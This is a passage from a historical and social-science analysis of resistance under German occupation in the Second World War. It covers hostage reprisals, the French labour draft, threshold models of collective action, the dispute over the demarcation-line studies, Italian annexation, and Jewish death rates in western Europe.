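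The timing rules out two of the three explanations for this campaign. In August 1941 the German army was still winning major battles deep inside the Soviet Union, and Vichy was not yet forcing anyone to work in Germany. But a disciplined underground party had gained an urgent reason to tie down German troops. Its members also had less to lose than most people, because persecution had already put many of them in prison or driven them into hiding. Kocher and colleagues see such persecution as a cause of resistance.

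The campaign did not mean that the French as a whole had stopped accommodating the Germans. Even de Gaulle opposed it for the time being. In October 1941, Time reported, he asked the French by radio not to kill Germans "in the present circumstances" and to observe five minutes of silence instead. On the same occasion, Pétain begged them to end the butchery.

### Whether shooting hostages deterred attacks

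After Moser's death the Germans declared that all French people in their custody were hostages. General Otto von Stülpnagel, the military commander in France, had three of them shot on 6 September 1941 after the next attack, which only slightly wounded a German soldier. Hitler thought this far too mild and wanted at least 50 more killed if the police failed to find the attackers, and at least 100 after any new attack. Stülpnagel objected, but the numbers rose. On 20 October communists killed the German commander of Nantes, and two days later the Germans shot 48 hostages. The youngest, Guy Môquet, was seventeen. After a similar attack in Bordeaux they shot another 50. Poulhès (2021), in *Les exécutions d’otages en France (septembre 1941-octobre 1943)*, counts 800 hostages shot in all.

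The best evidence that reprisals worked is that for about a month after the October shootings there were only minor attacks on property. Fear of another massacre may explain this, but so may de Gaulle's appeal or the time the small groups of attackers needed to regroup. On 28 November an attack on a brothel reserved for Germans killed two soldiers and a Frenchwoman, and more attacks followed in Paris. The Germans shot 95 hostages on 15 December. Within two weeks there was another attack, in Dijon.

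For the first five months of 1942, Poulhès matches each group of executions to the attack or attacks it was meant to punish. His list has three entries for attacks in January, three for February, one for March, eight for April and six for May. The Germans shot 251 hostages in the area under the Paris command over these months, and the attacks became more frequent. The list leaves out attacks that the Germans did not punish with executions, so part of the rise could reflect a stricter policy after Stülpnagel left in February. Even so, it is hard to find evidence in the list that the executions deterred attacks.

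The SS security police took over in June and suspended the shootings for two and a half months. They resumed them after a deadly attack at a Paris stadium on 5 August. On 11 August they shot 88 people, including relatives of wanted communists. In September they shot 116 more, two for each of the 58 Germans killed or wounded since 11 August. The resistance had caused those casualties in less than six weeks, after one of the largest mass shootings of the occupation. The Germans shot no more hostages until October 1943, when they executed 50 people four days after communists killed Julius Ritter, the SS officer responsible for the labour draft in France.

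Stülpnagel reached a similar conclusion. In January 1942 he wrote to Berlin that he doubted the shootings had much effect on the kind of people who carried out the attacks, and that he could no longer reconcile mass executions with his conscience. He resigned a month later. He had a stake in how the dispute was recorded, since he wanted Jünger's memorandum to give his side. The previous December he had also proposed shooting 100 hostages and deporting 1,000 Jews and 500 young communists.

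The continued attacks are not proof that the shootings provoked them. Communists had a political reason to go on, and their groups were gaining experience. Reprisals may still have frightened people who might otherwise have joined or helped. Opinion polls offer some evidence of this. In the spring of 1944, a secret polling service run by the Resistance asked about the execution in Algiers of Pierre Pucheu, a former Vichy interior minister. *Les sondages clandestins. Introduction* reports that 60 percent approved. But Vichy had threatened reprisals against the families of de Gaulle's politicians and against his supporters in France, and 75 percent thought that further executions should wait until the liberation.

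These polls were technically poor. Grémy notes that the service had only 21 interviewers, who slipped the questions into ordinary conversation, and that each question reached about 400 people. Hardly any of them seem to have been women. The organisers decided in advance that about a fifth of the sample should be resisters and three fifths sympathisers, and they left out collaborationists. The 60 percent figure therefore does not represent the country as a whole. The 75 percent figure is more informative, because it shows that even in a sample chosen to favour the Resistance, most people preferred to wait when action might bring harm to others.

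In the east, much worse reprisals failed to stop a growing partisan war. EHNE describes German troops surrounding entire regions and killing or deporting their inhabitants in 1942 and 1943, while Soviet and Yugoslav partisans became more dangerous. Reprisals deter people only if they expect to be safer when they obey, and in those regions a villager who stayed at home might die anyway. Most of the French hostages came from prisons and camps, and 81 percent of those shot in early 1942 under the Paris command were known communists. Other French people could therefore still expect to survive by keeping out of trouble.

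### Labour conscription and Stalingrad

Germany needed workers to replace the men it had sent to the front. Few French people volunteered, and in June 1942 Pierre Laval announced the Relève ("relief"), under which Germany would release one prisoner of war for every three skilled workers who went to work in Germany. On 14 July crowds denounced the scheme in 32 towns of the unoccupied zone. Two weeks later a resistance group blew up German recruitment offices in eight southern towns at the same hour. The scheme brought in too few workers over the summer, about 50,000, and a law of 4 September allowed the government to select people for work in Germany without their consent.

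The largest protest began on 15 October 1942 at the railway depots of Oullins, near Lyon, and grew to 12,000 strikers. Vichy released the strikers it had arrested. No resistance organisation had called the strike, although several then tried to spread it. At the time, the British had not yet won at El Alamein, the Allies had not landed in North Africa, and the Germans were still attacking in Stalingrad. A new demand could therefore produce open defiance before Germany was visibly losing and with little help from organisers.

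The law did not yet produce much evasion. Between October and February it sent more than 250,000 workers to Germany. Spina explains that people did not know how to survive without identity papers and ration tickets, and feared leaving their families with no income. If a man hid, the authorities might take an older colleague with children instead. Refusing also meant breaking French law, since the order came from the French state. Serge Ravanel, a resistance leader, recalled that families often threw out the messengers who urged their sons to refuse.

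The last German troops at Stalingrad surrendered on 2 February 1943. Two weeks later Vichy introduced the Service du travail obligatoire, or compulsory labour service, for all men born between October 1919 and the end of 1922. Bachmann and Grenard, in *Le service de travail obligatoire*, place the law in the context of Germany's shift to the defensive and Goebbels's proclamation of total war. The two events were connected, because heavy losses in Russia increased Germany's need for labour. A simple comparison of resistance before and after February 1943 therefore cannot separate the effect of the German defeat from that of the labour law.

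Even the two together did not bring about mass refusal in the following weeks. The 165,000 people who went in six weeks left at about twice the weekly rate of the previous months. Crowds tried to block trains at Romans-sur-Isère and elsewhere in March but delayed departures by a few hours at most. Underground leaders warned London that the draft might empty their movements, since it took young men and workers, their main recruits.

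The ages of recruits suggest that the February law was a stronger cause than German defeats. News of Stalingrad reached people of every age and should have drawn recruits from a wide range of ages, whereas the law applied mainly to men in their early twenties. In the southern department of Lozère, the average age of resisters fell from 33 or 34 in 1940–42 to 26 or 27 between November 1942 and June 1944. About three quarters of the fighters on the Glières plateau in the Alps in March 1944 were of draft age, as were 60 percent of the second wave of recruits in the Vercors massif. The draft may not account for all of this, because young men without families tend to fill armed bands in any war. It probably explains little of the sabotage and assassination by specialised squads, whose members were older. In Clermont-Ferrand they were around thirty, and hardly any had fled the draft.

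Germany never imposed a labour draft in Denmark, yet strikes there brought down the policy of cooperation in August 1943. The Dutch strikes of spring 1943, by contrast, began within hours of a German demand for labour. German defeats could evidently encourage defiance even where there was no conscription, although in France conscription determined who had to choose and when.

Forced departures from France had collapsed by the summer of 1943. More than 600,000 people had left before August, and only a few tens of thousands followed. The labour draft was still law, but it had become easier to evade. Farmers were hiding young men, and had more reason to after June, when the draft reached their own sons. Doctors sold or gave away false certificates. In July the Resistance set up a committee under the journalist Yves Farge to fund the struggle against the draft and mass-produce forged papers.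 Organisers had been unable to stop the trains in March, but they mattered a great deal in the summer.

Officials also changed their conduct. The Ministère du Travail describes its labour inspectors as torn between fear of the occupation authorities, fear of the prefects and the orders they received. One of them, Jean Isméolari, ran review boards in Paris that exempted 30,000 people, and nobody denounced him. From the second half of 1943 many policemen stopped looking for draft evaders. By then the Allies were in Italy and Mussolini had fallen. A policeman might sympathise with the evaders, fear that arrests that had seemed routine in 1942 could endanger his career after a German defeat, or both.

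### From hiding places to armed bands

In March 1943 "maquis", a Corsican word for dense scrub, became the common French name for the bands of young men hiding in the hills and forests, and later for the armed groups that grew out of them. No resistance leader had planned for them. Jean Moulin, de Gaulle's delegate in France, had too little money to support them and worried about who would control them. The Allies did not want a premature rising that might bring more German troops to France before the invasion. The communists preferred to fight in the cities. The young men went anyway because they imagined that a powerful organisation would look after them, and they soon asked for weapons.

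Most evaders never fought. Spina estimates that only 40,000 to 50,000 of nearly 250,000 joined a maquis, while about three quarters of the total hid on farms and a tenth at home. Chemins de mémoire's *The maquis* says only that at least 10 percent joined, mostly out of patriotism. Many of the others may simply have wanted to avoid working in German factories that Allied aircraft were bombing. They broke the law and took a risk, but this report counts that as resistance only if they meant to act against the occupier.

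Men who fled the labour draft took months to become fighters. Resistance in the Dordogne had been fairly modest before the draft, which Musée Voulgre's *The introduction of the compulsory labour service (STO)* calls a "detonator". But the first maquis of the Double, a forest in that department, formed only in the autumn. Across the country, the maquis then lost between a quarter and half of their members to the hard winter of 1943–44. Men who had come only to escape the draft were often the first to go home, and some accepted an amnesty from Vichy.

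The maquis recovered from its losses in spring 1944, although forced departures had almost stopped. Spina finds that the new recruits joined more to fight for the liberation than from fear of the draft. The approaching Allied invasion therefore explains the growth of 1944 better than the draft does, even though evaders remained the core of many bands. In Ain and the neighbouring Jura mountains, the maquis grew from 485 men at the end of 1943 to more than 7,000 in June 1944. The Allies were also dropping many more weapons by then, so recruits had a better chance of getting a gun and of winning.

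German reprisals grew worse at the same time. In June 1944 German troops hanged 99 men at Tulle, and at Oradour-sur-Glane they killed most of the inhabitants and destroyed the village. The maquis kept growing, but their military effect stayed small. Spina attributes 2 percent of German losses in France in 1944 to them.

### Ten people and their thresholds

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter offered an explanation for why action can lag far behind opinion and then spread quickly. He assumed that each person joins a risky action once a certain number of others have joined. This number, the person's threshold, may be low because they are brave, angry or single, or high because they have children to feed.

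In a hypothetical group of ten people, thresholds run from 0 to 9. Anna, whose threshold is 0, acts alone. Ben needs one other person, so he joins her. The next person needs two and now has them, and so on until all ten resist. If Ben were slightly more cautious, with a threshold of 2 instead of 1, Anna would still act, but nobody would follow because everyone else would be waiting for at least two people. An observer would see one fanatic and nine obedient citizens, although the group is almost the same as before.

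A hostage shooting that frightens Ben can thus stop the other nine without affecting Anna. This is one possible explanation for why attacks continued in 1942 while the polls showed caution. A forged ration card or a safe farm would restart the whole sequence if it brought Ben's threshold back to 1. Lowering the most timid person's threshold from 9 to 3 would change nothing as long as Ben held back.

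The model also suggests why it is so hard to say how much Stalingrad and the labour draft each contributed. Suppose ten people start with the thresholds in the first row of the table below. German defeats lower every threshold above 0 by one. The draft threatens only two people and lowers their thresholds from 3 to 1.

| Situation | Thresholds | Number who resist |
|---|---|---|
| Before either event | 0, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 1 |
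| German defeats only | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 |
| Labour draft only | 0, 1, 1, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 3 |
| Both | 0, 0, 0, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |

The defeats alone produce no new resisters and the draft alone produces two, but together they produce nine. There is no correct way to divide those nine between the two causes. The numbers are invented, and nobody can measure a real person's threshold in advance, so a historian could choose thresholds to fit almost any outcome. The model is more useful for showing what is possible than for proving what happened in 1943.

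The model also assumes that people know how many others are acting, which was difficult under the occupation because newspapers were censored and people in hiding avoided notice. The BBC partly solved this problem. In March 1943 it turned some 5,000 evaders in Haute-Savoie into a national legend, and Spina thinks this encouraged others to refuse. Listeners in Lille could learn about strikes in Lyon. The broadcasts exaggerated how united the French were, but in this model people respond to the number of resisters they believe there are, so the exaggeration can itself increase resistance.

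In *Now Out of Never* (1991), on the revolutions of 1989 in eastern Europe, the economist Timur Kuran argued that people who fear punishment hide their real views in public, which he called preference falsification. Each person then sees a crowd that appears loyal and underestimates how many others are pretending. A government may misjudge its support for the same reason. The officials who read mail for Vichy could copy out what people had written, but anyone who suspected their letters were being read had a reason to write carefully.

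On 26 April 1944 a crowd in Paris cheered Pétain. On 26 August crowds on the Champs-Élysées celebrated the city's liberation. The two crowds need not have contained the same people. Some of those who cheered Pétain had probably hidden their views, but others may have honoured an old soldier while hoping that the Germans would lose. People also hid their views after the liberation, when it was safer to claim to have always supported the Resistance. This is a good reason to distrust later memories of secret opposition.

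### How communities kept resistance going

Whether a person joins a resistance depends on who else has joined, as well as how many. A farmer deciding whether to shelter a stranger cares more about what his neighbours will do than about a strike in another city. The political scientist Roger Petersen based his account of resistance on such local ties in *Resistance and Rebellion* (2001). His main case was Lithuania in the 1940s, particularly resistance to Soviet rule.

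Petersen places people on a scale from −3 (the most active collaborators) to +3 (members of mobile armed bands). Neutral people are at 0, and people who take part in unarmed, unorganised acts, such as writing slogans or joining a demonstration, are at +1. People at +2 live at home but belong to a local armed organisation or supply it with food, shelter and information. He considers them essential because a band in the forest cannot last long without them.

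Different causes move people to different points on the scale. Resentment and safety in numbers may be enough to bring someone to a demonstration. Supporting an armed band for months requires more, which Petersen finds in close communities where people depend on one another, admire those who take risks and shame those who refuse to help. A few respected people who act first can bring in the rest. Once a community has committed itself, threats against informers help hold it together, as does a tendency to treat small successes as signs that victory is near.

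French evidence fits the part of this account about support from people at home. Mayors, priests and schoolteachers helped place evaders on farms. According to Chemins de mémoire, maquis leaders mostly chose inhabited hills over high mountains because they needed to be near enough to villages to get food and far enough away to escape. A farmer who fed the maquis risked his house and his life, and his neighbours could protect him by saying nothing.

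But local ties cannot explain why so much of the violence came in the last months of the occupation. Monteiro and Kocher's *Political Violence during the German Occupation of France 1940-44* describes a database built from some 160,000 file cards that a French committee of historians had compiled by 1980. The preliminary results show more German repression and more French resistance in places with many political extremists of the left and the right, which supports a local explanation based on old enmities as well as solidarity. Their work on the area around the demarcation line also led Monteiro and Kocher to stress how far organised resistance served Allied plans to liberate France, and to doubt explanations that look only at local conditions. In July 1944 about 4,000 maquisards held the Vercors plateau and waited for Allied reinforcements that did not arrive. German troops killed more than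 600 of the maquisards.

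## Whether ruling through local authorities reduced resistance

Colonial administrators often defended indirect rule by arguing that people were less likely to rebel against their own leaders than against foreigners. Germany hoped that working through Vichy and the Danish cabinet would limit resistance in much the same way. At first sight, the contrast between Denmark and Poland seems to support this reasoning. Denmark stayed fairly quiet for three years under its own government, while Poland, which had no such government, produced a large underground army.

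Comparing occupied countries is a poor way to test whether ruling through local authorities reduced resistance, because Germany did not choose at random which countries kept a government. It tended to leave one where it expected little trouble, and it treated the Poles so brutally that they would have had reason to resist even under a local government. Ferwerda and Miller (2014), in *Political Devolution and Resistance to Foreign Rule*, therefore looked for places that differed only in who governed them, and thought they had found them along the demarcation line that the 1940 armistice drew through France.

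### Communes on either side of the demarcation line

Their method, a regression discontinuity design, compares places just on either side of a border that was drawn for reasons unrelated to those places. Villages far apart may differ in wealth, politics and terrain, but villages close to such a border should on average be similar on both sides. If the two sides then have different rulers and different amounts of resistance, the difference in rulers probably caused the difference in resistance.

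The researcher has to choose a bandwidth, the distance from the border within which villages are included. A wider bandwidth provides more villages to compare, but they are less alike. At any bandwidth, the comparison fails if the border followed something that itself affected resistance.

Ferwerda and Miller studied communes, the smallest units of French local government, in the departments of Charente, Vienne, Cher and Saône-et-Loire. They left out 119 of the 1,548 communes because the demarcation line ran through them and the records did not show on which side an attack had happened. In the rest, they counted acts of sabotage and "fighting", which meant armed attacks on German personnel and collaborators. They compared communes within a set distance of the demarcation line, using limits from 10 to 25 kilometres. On each side, they fitted a straight line relating the number of attacks to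 distance from the demarcation line, then measured the gap between the two fitted lines at zero distance.

They argued that the line's route was locally arbitrary, which is plausible because it cut through villages and fields. The French Ministère de la Défense also describes the route as abstract and arbitrary, and adds that the Germans altered it on the ground to suit their whims or demands.

In Ferwerda and Miller's data, the 159 communes within 10 kilometres of the line on the German side had 162 acts of sabotage, about 1.02 each, while the 149 on the Vichy side had 59, or 0.40 each. These are simple averages. Ferwerda and Miller used the same records to estimate the jump at the line, and concluded that handing authority to a native government had significantly lowered resistance.

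They attributed this to co-optation. In their account, domestic groups that received a share of power were less likely to resist, and violence was higher in regions dominated by groups the regime shut out.

### Where Hitler wanted the railways

In *Lines of Demarcation*, Kocher and Monteiro (2016) replied that the line was not arbitrary in the way that mattered. They relied on Hermann Böhme's history of the armistice, which describes a meeting between Hitler and his senior generals three days before the French and German delegations met. Hitler set out seven guidelines for the terms, only one of which concerned the shape of the occupied zone. Its aim was to keep certain connections across France in German hands.

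General Alfred Jodl then drew the demarcation line on a map so that the occupied zone included an east–west connection from Belfort through Le Creusot, Moulins, Bourges and Tours to Nantes, and a north–south one from Tours through Angoulême and Bordeaux to the Spanish border. Within days Hitler made clear to Mussolini and to Franco's representatives that he meant railways, and he named the railway from Paris through Tours to Bordeaux. Before the demarcation line came into force, newspapers reported that it would run about 20 kilometres east of that railway.

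Germany also wanted a French government to sign the armistice, so it had reason to leave France as much land as it could spare. A border drawn to do this while keeping the railway under German control would often run just beyond the tracks. In Cher and Saône-et-Loire, the demarcation line ran close to the trunk railway for long stretches, with the railway on the German side.

Trunk railways usually had two tracks, so Kocher and Monteiro used double track to identify important railways. Near the demarcation line, the German side had 2.5 to 4 times as much double track as the Vichy side, depending on how far from the line they measured. Among communes within 20 kilometres of the line, the nearest double-track railway was on average 3.6 kilometres away on the German side and 11.7 kilometres away on the Vichy side.

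Resisters had good reason to attack these railways, since they carried German troops and supplies. At least 66 percent of the sabotage in the four departments targeted railways of some kind. Only 17 percent of communes had a double-track line, but 78 percent of all sabotage took place in them, or about 17 times as many attacks per commune as elsewhere.

Kocher and Monteiro then compared communes on a trunk line only with each other, and did the same for communes that were not on one. They made these comparisons first with their own count of attacks and then with Ferwerda and Miller's. The table gives the results for the second count. The numbers of communes with double track follow from the averages they published.

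| Within 10 km of the demarcation line | German side | Vichy side |
|---|---|---|
| Communes | 159 | 149 |
| Communes with a double-track railway | 53 | 18 |
| Sabotage per commune, all communes | 1.02 | 0.40 |
| Sabotage per commune, with double track | 2.81 | 2.61 |
| Sabotage per commune, without double track | 0.12 | 0.09 |

Nearly all of the original gap comes from the difference in railways. A third of the German-side communes had a trunk railway, compared with about an eighth of those on the Vichy side. If a third of the Vichy communes had also had one, and the sabotage rates for communes with and without one had stayed the same, the Vichy average would have been 0.93 instead of 0.40, and the gap would have shrunk from 0.62 to 0.09. None of the remaining differences is statistically significant at any bandwidth, and communes with double track within 20 kilometres had slightly more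 sabotage on the Vichy side.

The result for fighting is less clear. Communes with double-track railways had almost three times as many armed attacks on people as communes without them, even though such attacks do not require a railway. When Kocher and Monteiro control for railways, six of their eight comparisons show more fighting on the Vichy side, the opposite of what Ferwerda and Miller's theory predicts, but none of the eight differences is statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

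Another weakness they found is that the study had few communes right at the line, where its design is meant to give the best information. By their count, 119 communes had their centre within 2.5 kilometres of the line, and 106 of those dropped out because the line crossed them. Ferwerda and Miller were therefore mostly comparing places several kilometres from the line, where it matters less that its exact position was arbitrary.

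### Attacks after the line had gone

The dates of the attacks are as much of a problem for the original study as their locations. Germany dismantled the demarcation line early in 1943, after its troops had moved into the Vichy zone. Only 32 of the 686 acts of sabotage with a full date took place before then. More than half of the recorded attacks came after the Normandy landings.

By the time of most of these attacks, a band based in a village in the former Vichy zone could walk a few kilometres and blow up a railway in the formerly occupied zone. The location of an attack therefore doesn't show which regime had angered the attackers. The regimes also differed less by then, because German troops were in both zones.

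By 1944 the Allies were also coordinating attacks. Their Plan Vert ("Green Plan") aimed to cut French railways so that Germany could not reinforce Normandy. A French general reported that 200 trains stood idle in Charente and Vienne on 21 June 1944 for lack of locomotives, and that sabotage had made the rail centres of Chalon-sur-Saône and Paray-le-Monial unusable. Resisters chose many of the exact spots themselves, but attacks on the trunk lines would hurt the Germans most.

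### Ferwerda and Miller's reply

Ferwerda and Miller replied to a working version of this criticism in July 2015 in *Rail Lines and Demarcation Lines*, which Kocher and Monteiro quote and rebut in the appendix to their published article. Ferwerda and Miller accepted that the north–south connection was a railway, but suggested that Böhme might have meant a road or a line of communication for the east–west one. This is unlikely, because Böhme used the same word for both connections in the same sentence, and the towns listed lay on the double-track network.

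Ferwerda and Miller made a better point when they argued that many idiosyncratic factors had determined the line's final course. Hitler's priorities did not determine all of it, because German commanders adjusted the line locally and the armistice commission negotiated further changes. Their argument may be right, but it does not fix the research design. Even if trunk railways ended up mostly on one side by accident, the two sides still differed in how many targets they offered.

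They also pointed out that in Charente and Vienne the Paris–Bordeaux railway lay about 20 kilometres from the demarcation line, too far away to affect comparisons within 10 kilometres of the line. Kocher and Monteiro answered that the demarcation line bulged closer to the railway in two places. The railway also ran alongside the main road and through Poitiers and Angoulême, and the Vichy side of those departments had no towns of that size. Being near the railway could therefore affect resistance even in communes it didn't pass through.

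The main new evidence in the reply was statistical. Ferwerda and Miller measured the total length of track in each commune, counting double track twice, and looked only at sabotage against railways. After adjusting for track length, they still found significantly more railway sabotage in the German zone. But a branch line between two small towns was worth far less than half as much to the German army as a trunk line, so the weighting overstates the targets available on the Vichy side. When they calculated attacks per kilometre of multiple-track railway, the zones did not differ significantly at any bandwidth. They also didn't explain why they had switched from counting all sabotage to counting only railway sabotage.

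On the Allied plans, Ferwerda and Miller argued that resistance was mostly local, and that a published list of Plan Vert targets included only Poitiers and Angoulême among the communes they had studied. Kocher and Monteiro say that this list belongs to a different operation, Plan Grenouille ("Frog"), which targeted hoists and turntables in railway depots. Kocher and Monteiro agree that most resisters lived near where they fought. But local resisters could still cross the border once it was unguarded, so this does not help Ferwerda and Miller's argument much.

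In the end, the two teams disagreed about method. Ferwerda and Miller thought an imperfect natural experiment was better than none, while Kocher and Monteiro thought it could be worse, because it makes people too confident in a biased estimate. In this dispute, a sentence in a book about the armistice weakened Ferwerda and Miller's case more than any change to the regression did. *Lines of Demarcation* argues more generally that a natural experiment deserves no more trust than the historical research used to show that it was one.

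### What the French comparison can still tell

Kocher and Monteiro make the stronger case, but they did not show that native rule had no effect. Only 18 of the communes on a trunk line lay within 10 kilometres of the demarcation line on the Vichy side, and the number of attacks varied enormously from one commune to the next. The estimated difference is 0.2 attacks per commune, but the true difference could be about two in either direction, which would matter a great deal to an occupier.

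The communes closest to the line also hint that ruling through Vichy may have reduced resistance somewhat. In Kocher and Monteiro's own data, the 16 trunk-line communes within 5 kilometres of the line on the German side had 24 acts of sabotage before the Normandy landings, while the 11 on the Vichy side had 2. A gap this large would arise by chance about 9 percent of the time. The evidence is thin, because the gap shrinks at 10 and 20 kilometres and reverses when all the communes are included. Kocher and Monteiro also ran 50 versions of Ferwerda and Miller's regression with an adjustment for railways, and 5 showed a significant effect at the 10 percent level, about as many as chance would produce.

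Railways may not be the only difference between the two sides of the demarcation line. Hitler expressly wanted the arms works at Le Creusot on the German side, and factories, roads and towns tend to follow trunk lines. Kocher and Monteiro accept that they cannot fully explain where sabotage happened or measure the exact effect of a railway.

Co-optation is a separate claim because it concerns which groups resisted, not only which zone they lived in. The persecution of French communists and their early part in the armed campaign give it some support. Testing it by comparing regions is difficult for a similar reason, since industrial railway towns probably had both many left-wing voters and many targets, and either could explain more sabotage there.

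Even a perfect comparison across the demarcation line would miss any effect Vichy had equally on both sides, which may have been its greatest service to Germany. Pétain's appeals to obey and the orders of French ministries reached both zones. If his government made people in Poitiers and Limoges equally reluctant to resist, a study that subtracts one side from the other will put the effect at zero.

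### Direct German rule in northern Italy

A later study of Italy used a border with no obvious connection to railways. Italy surrendered to the Allies in September 1943, and Germany occupied the north and centre. Most of that territory went to the Italian Social Republic, a fascist state under Mussolini in which Italians ran the administration and Germans controlled military operations. Germany in effect annexed the rest, two "operational zones" in the northeast. Nazi governors responsible to Hitler ruled these zones, replaced Italian officials with Germans and Austrians, and set up special courts that applied German law.

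*The Political Legacy of Nazi Annexation* (Cannella, Makarin and Pique, 2024) compares municipalities on either side of the boundary, using only the stretch that separated Belluno and Udine, under German rule, from Treviso, Venice and Vicenza, under Mussolini. Germany took Udine because a mountain pass at its far northern end led to Austria, and Belluno to avoid a gap between its two zones. Neither reason concerned the villages along the southern edge, where the boundary followed provincial borders of little importance.

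They found no significant differences between the two sides before 1943 in votes in 1919 and 1921, ethnic composition, occupations or altitude. The average distance to the nearest railway was also similar, differing by an estimated half a kilometre or so. They did not separate trunk lines from branch lines, but Allied bombers, which also sought valuable targets, struck both sides about equally.

German rule was more violent. Just inside the annexed area, the Germans deported about 0.84 more people per 1,000 inhabitants to concentration camps than just outside it, mostly political prisoners who were not Jewish. The average deportation rate across northern Italy was 0.47 per 1,000. Attacks involving German forces killed about 1.27 more people per 1,000, while attacks by Italian fascists alone killed 0.34 fewer. The estimates for deportations and German violence are significant only at the 10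 percent level, and the increase in total deaths is not statistically significant.

The political effects lasted for decades. Between 1946 and 1987, the communists' share of the vote was 3.7 percentage points higher in the formerly annexed municipalities, and the neo-fascists' share was 0.8 points higher. The Christian Democrats, who led nearly every Italian government of the period, did 3.7 points worse. In a 1978 referendum, support for repealing a law that had widened police powers was 3.8 points higher there. Cannella and colleagues think that harsh foreign rule left people distrustful of the state in general. Distrust explains the votes for both extremes better than gratitude to the communist partisans, which would not have helped the neo-fascists.

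Deportations show how an occupier behaved, and later votes show what people thought of the state afterwards, but neither measures resistance during the occupation, which was what Ferwerda and Miller studied. Cannella and colleagues also measured resistance and found that partisan bands were no more common on the German side, and that the average municipality there was no closer to one. But the estimate is imprecise. About a tenth of northern municipalities had a band, and the results are consistent with a rate nearly three times as high under direct German rule, or with almost no bands at all. The data also show only where bands were based, not how often they attacked.

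Italians also faced a different choice from the French. Mussolini's republic was founded when Germany was already losing, and its own militias fought the partisans, so native rule gave Italians another enemy as well as a buffer against the Germans. More deportations under direct German rule could have driven some people to join the partisans and frightened others into staying at home. If these two effects were of similar size, the number of partisans would have been about the same under either kind of rule, even though the difference mattered a great deal to the people living under it.

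Neither border therefore shows that indirect rule pacifies a country. The Danish strikes of August 1943 suggest that a native government could keep order only while enough people believed it still protected them. The Italian figures give some reason to think that such a government could protect people, since there was less German violence even in a fascist government's territory than in the land next to it.

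## Whether accommodation saved lives or served Germany

For Jews in occupied western Europe, protection from deportation mattered most. Germany began mass deportations from the Netherlands, Belgium and France in July 1942, yet about three quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands died, while about three quarters of those in France survived. Moore points out that Raul Hilberg listed the victims from each country in 1961, but the differences between countries became obvious only when other scholars turned his totals into percentages.

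The table's figures for those three countries come from *The Netherlands*, by the historians Griffioen and Zeller. The Norwegian figures and the Danish population come from *Swords or Shields?* (2011), by the political scientist Hollander. The Danish death rate comes from *Preface for Vichy France and the Jews*, by Marrus and Paxton.

| Country | Jewish population | Deaths | Share killed | Who governed |
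|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 140,000 | 104,000 | 74% | German civilian commissioner, above Dutch officials |
| Norway | 1,700 | up to 786 | up to 46% | German civilian commissioner, with Quisling's party in office |
| Belgium | 66,000 | 25,000 | 38% | German generals, above Belgian officials |
| France | 320,000 | 80,000 | 25% | Vichy, with German generals in the north |
| Denmark | 7,850 | about 100 | 1.3% | Danish cabinet until August 1943 |

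Hollander counts everyone the Germans deported, including those who came back. This makes little difference for Norway, where few returned, but it raises his Danish rate to 6.1 percent. He also has a much higher figure for Belgium, 53 percent, so the order of Belgium and Norway may need to be reversed.

### Explanations that fit the table

Popular antisemitism explains little of the difference in Jewish death rates between countries. Hollander calls the Netherlands arguably the least antisemitic country in Europe, and the French were more hostile to Jews by most standards, yet a larger share of Jews died in the Netherlands. The type of German rule explains more. The death rate was highest under civilian commissioners who answered to Hitler, lower under generals, and lowest in Denmark, where Germany worked through diplomats. But ranking the countries by whether a native government survived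 gives almost the same order, and five countries are too few to separate the two effects.

Geography also confuses the comparison. Norwegian and Danish Jews could flee to neutral Sweden, and about half of Norway's Jews did. Without that escape route, Norway's death rate would presumably have been close to the Dutch one. Hollander compared when deportations began with death rates across the whole German sphere and found only a weak, statistically insignificant relationship.

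Griffioen and Zeller avoid some of these problems by comparing three neighbouring countries in detail. They emphasise how much freedom the German security police had. In the Netherlands, the police ran the deportations almost alone and relied on deception. EHRI's *General Introduction Part II*, a longer version of their comparison, describes the methods. The police first sent call-up letters, which about half the recipients ignored. The police then took hostages and threatened anyone who failed to report with Mauthausen, the camp where nearly all the men seized in Amsterdam in February 1941 had died. Compared with Mauthausen, "work in the East" seemed the lesser evil.

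They also handed out temporary exemptions, which covered 46,000 people in December 1942, and then gradually withdrew them. Many families relied on these papers instead of going into hiding. Others thought they were safe because they were already in a Dutch labour camp, a hospital or an orphanage. The Germans emptied the labour camps in October 1942 and took the men's families as well, more than 12,000 people in all.

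In Belgium the Germans also began with call-up letters, but from mid-August 1942 they used violent roundups, and the remaining Jews soon went underground. More than 90 percent of them were immigrants or refugees, and many had fled persecution before. Their Jewish Defence Committee worked with the Belgian resistance, and Moore credits it with helping up to 12,000 adults and 3,000 to 4,000 children to survive, many of them living openly under false names. The labour draft of October 1942 also drove other Belgians into hiding, so escape networks grew about eight months earlier than in the Netherlands. By the time the Dutch had similar networks, in mid-1943, the Germans had deported most of the country's Jews.

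Griffioen and Zeller think the February strike of 1941 contributed to this difference. The Germans learned from it that public violence against Dutch Jews caused unrest, so they proceeded more quietly. Suppressing the strike also frightened people who might have resisted later. The strike may therefore have made the deportations more efficient, though the strikers could not have foreseen that.

The role of the local police is easier to measure. The last two rows of this table follow from the numbers in the EHRI comparison.

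| | Netherlands | Belgium | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| German policemen | 4,700 | 1,800 | 7,400 |
| Share of victims who fell to the native regular police | 24% | 17% | at least 61% |
| The same people as a share of all Jews in the country | 19% | 7% | 15% |
| Jews who fell to the Germans in other ways, as a share of all Jews | 58% | 31% | 10% |

The French figures include people who died in French internment camps. Griffioen and Zeller conclude that the police explain about a third of the gap between the Netherlands and Belgium, which is right if one simply subtracts 7 from 19 and compares the result with the gap in death rates. But the French police took twice as large a share of the Jewish population as the Belgian police did, yet more Jews survived in France. The larger difference, shown in the bottom row, is that German forces and their helpers caught a far smaller share of Jews on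 their own in France than in either of the other countries.

### Governments with something to bargain with

Hollander argues that a government in office had leverage because Germany needed food, factories, soldiers and public order, and could get them most easily from a cooperative government. If Germany pushed too hard for the deportation of Jews, it risked losing that cooperation. Leaders who delivered what the war effort required could therefore delay or refuse deportations. The Danish cabinet's threat to resign worked this way.

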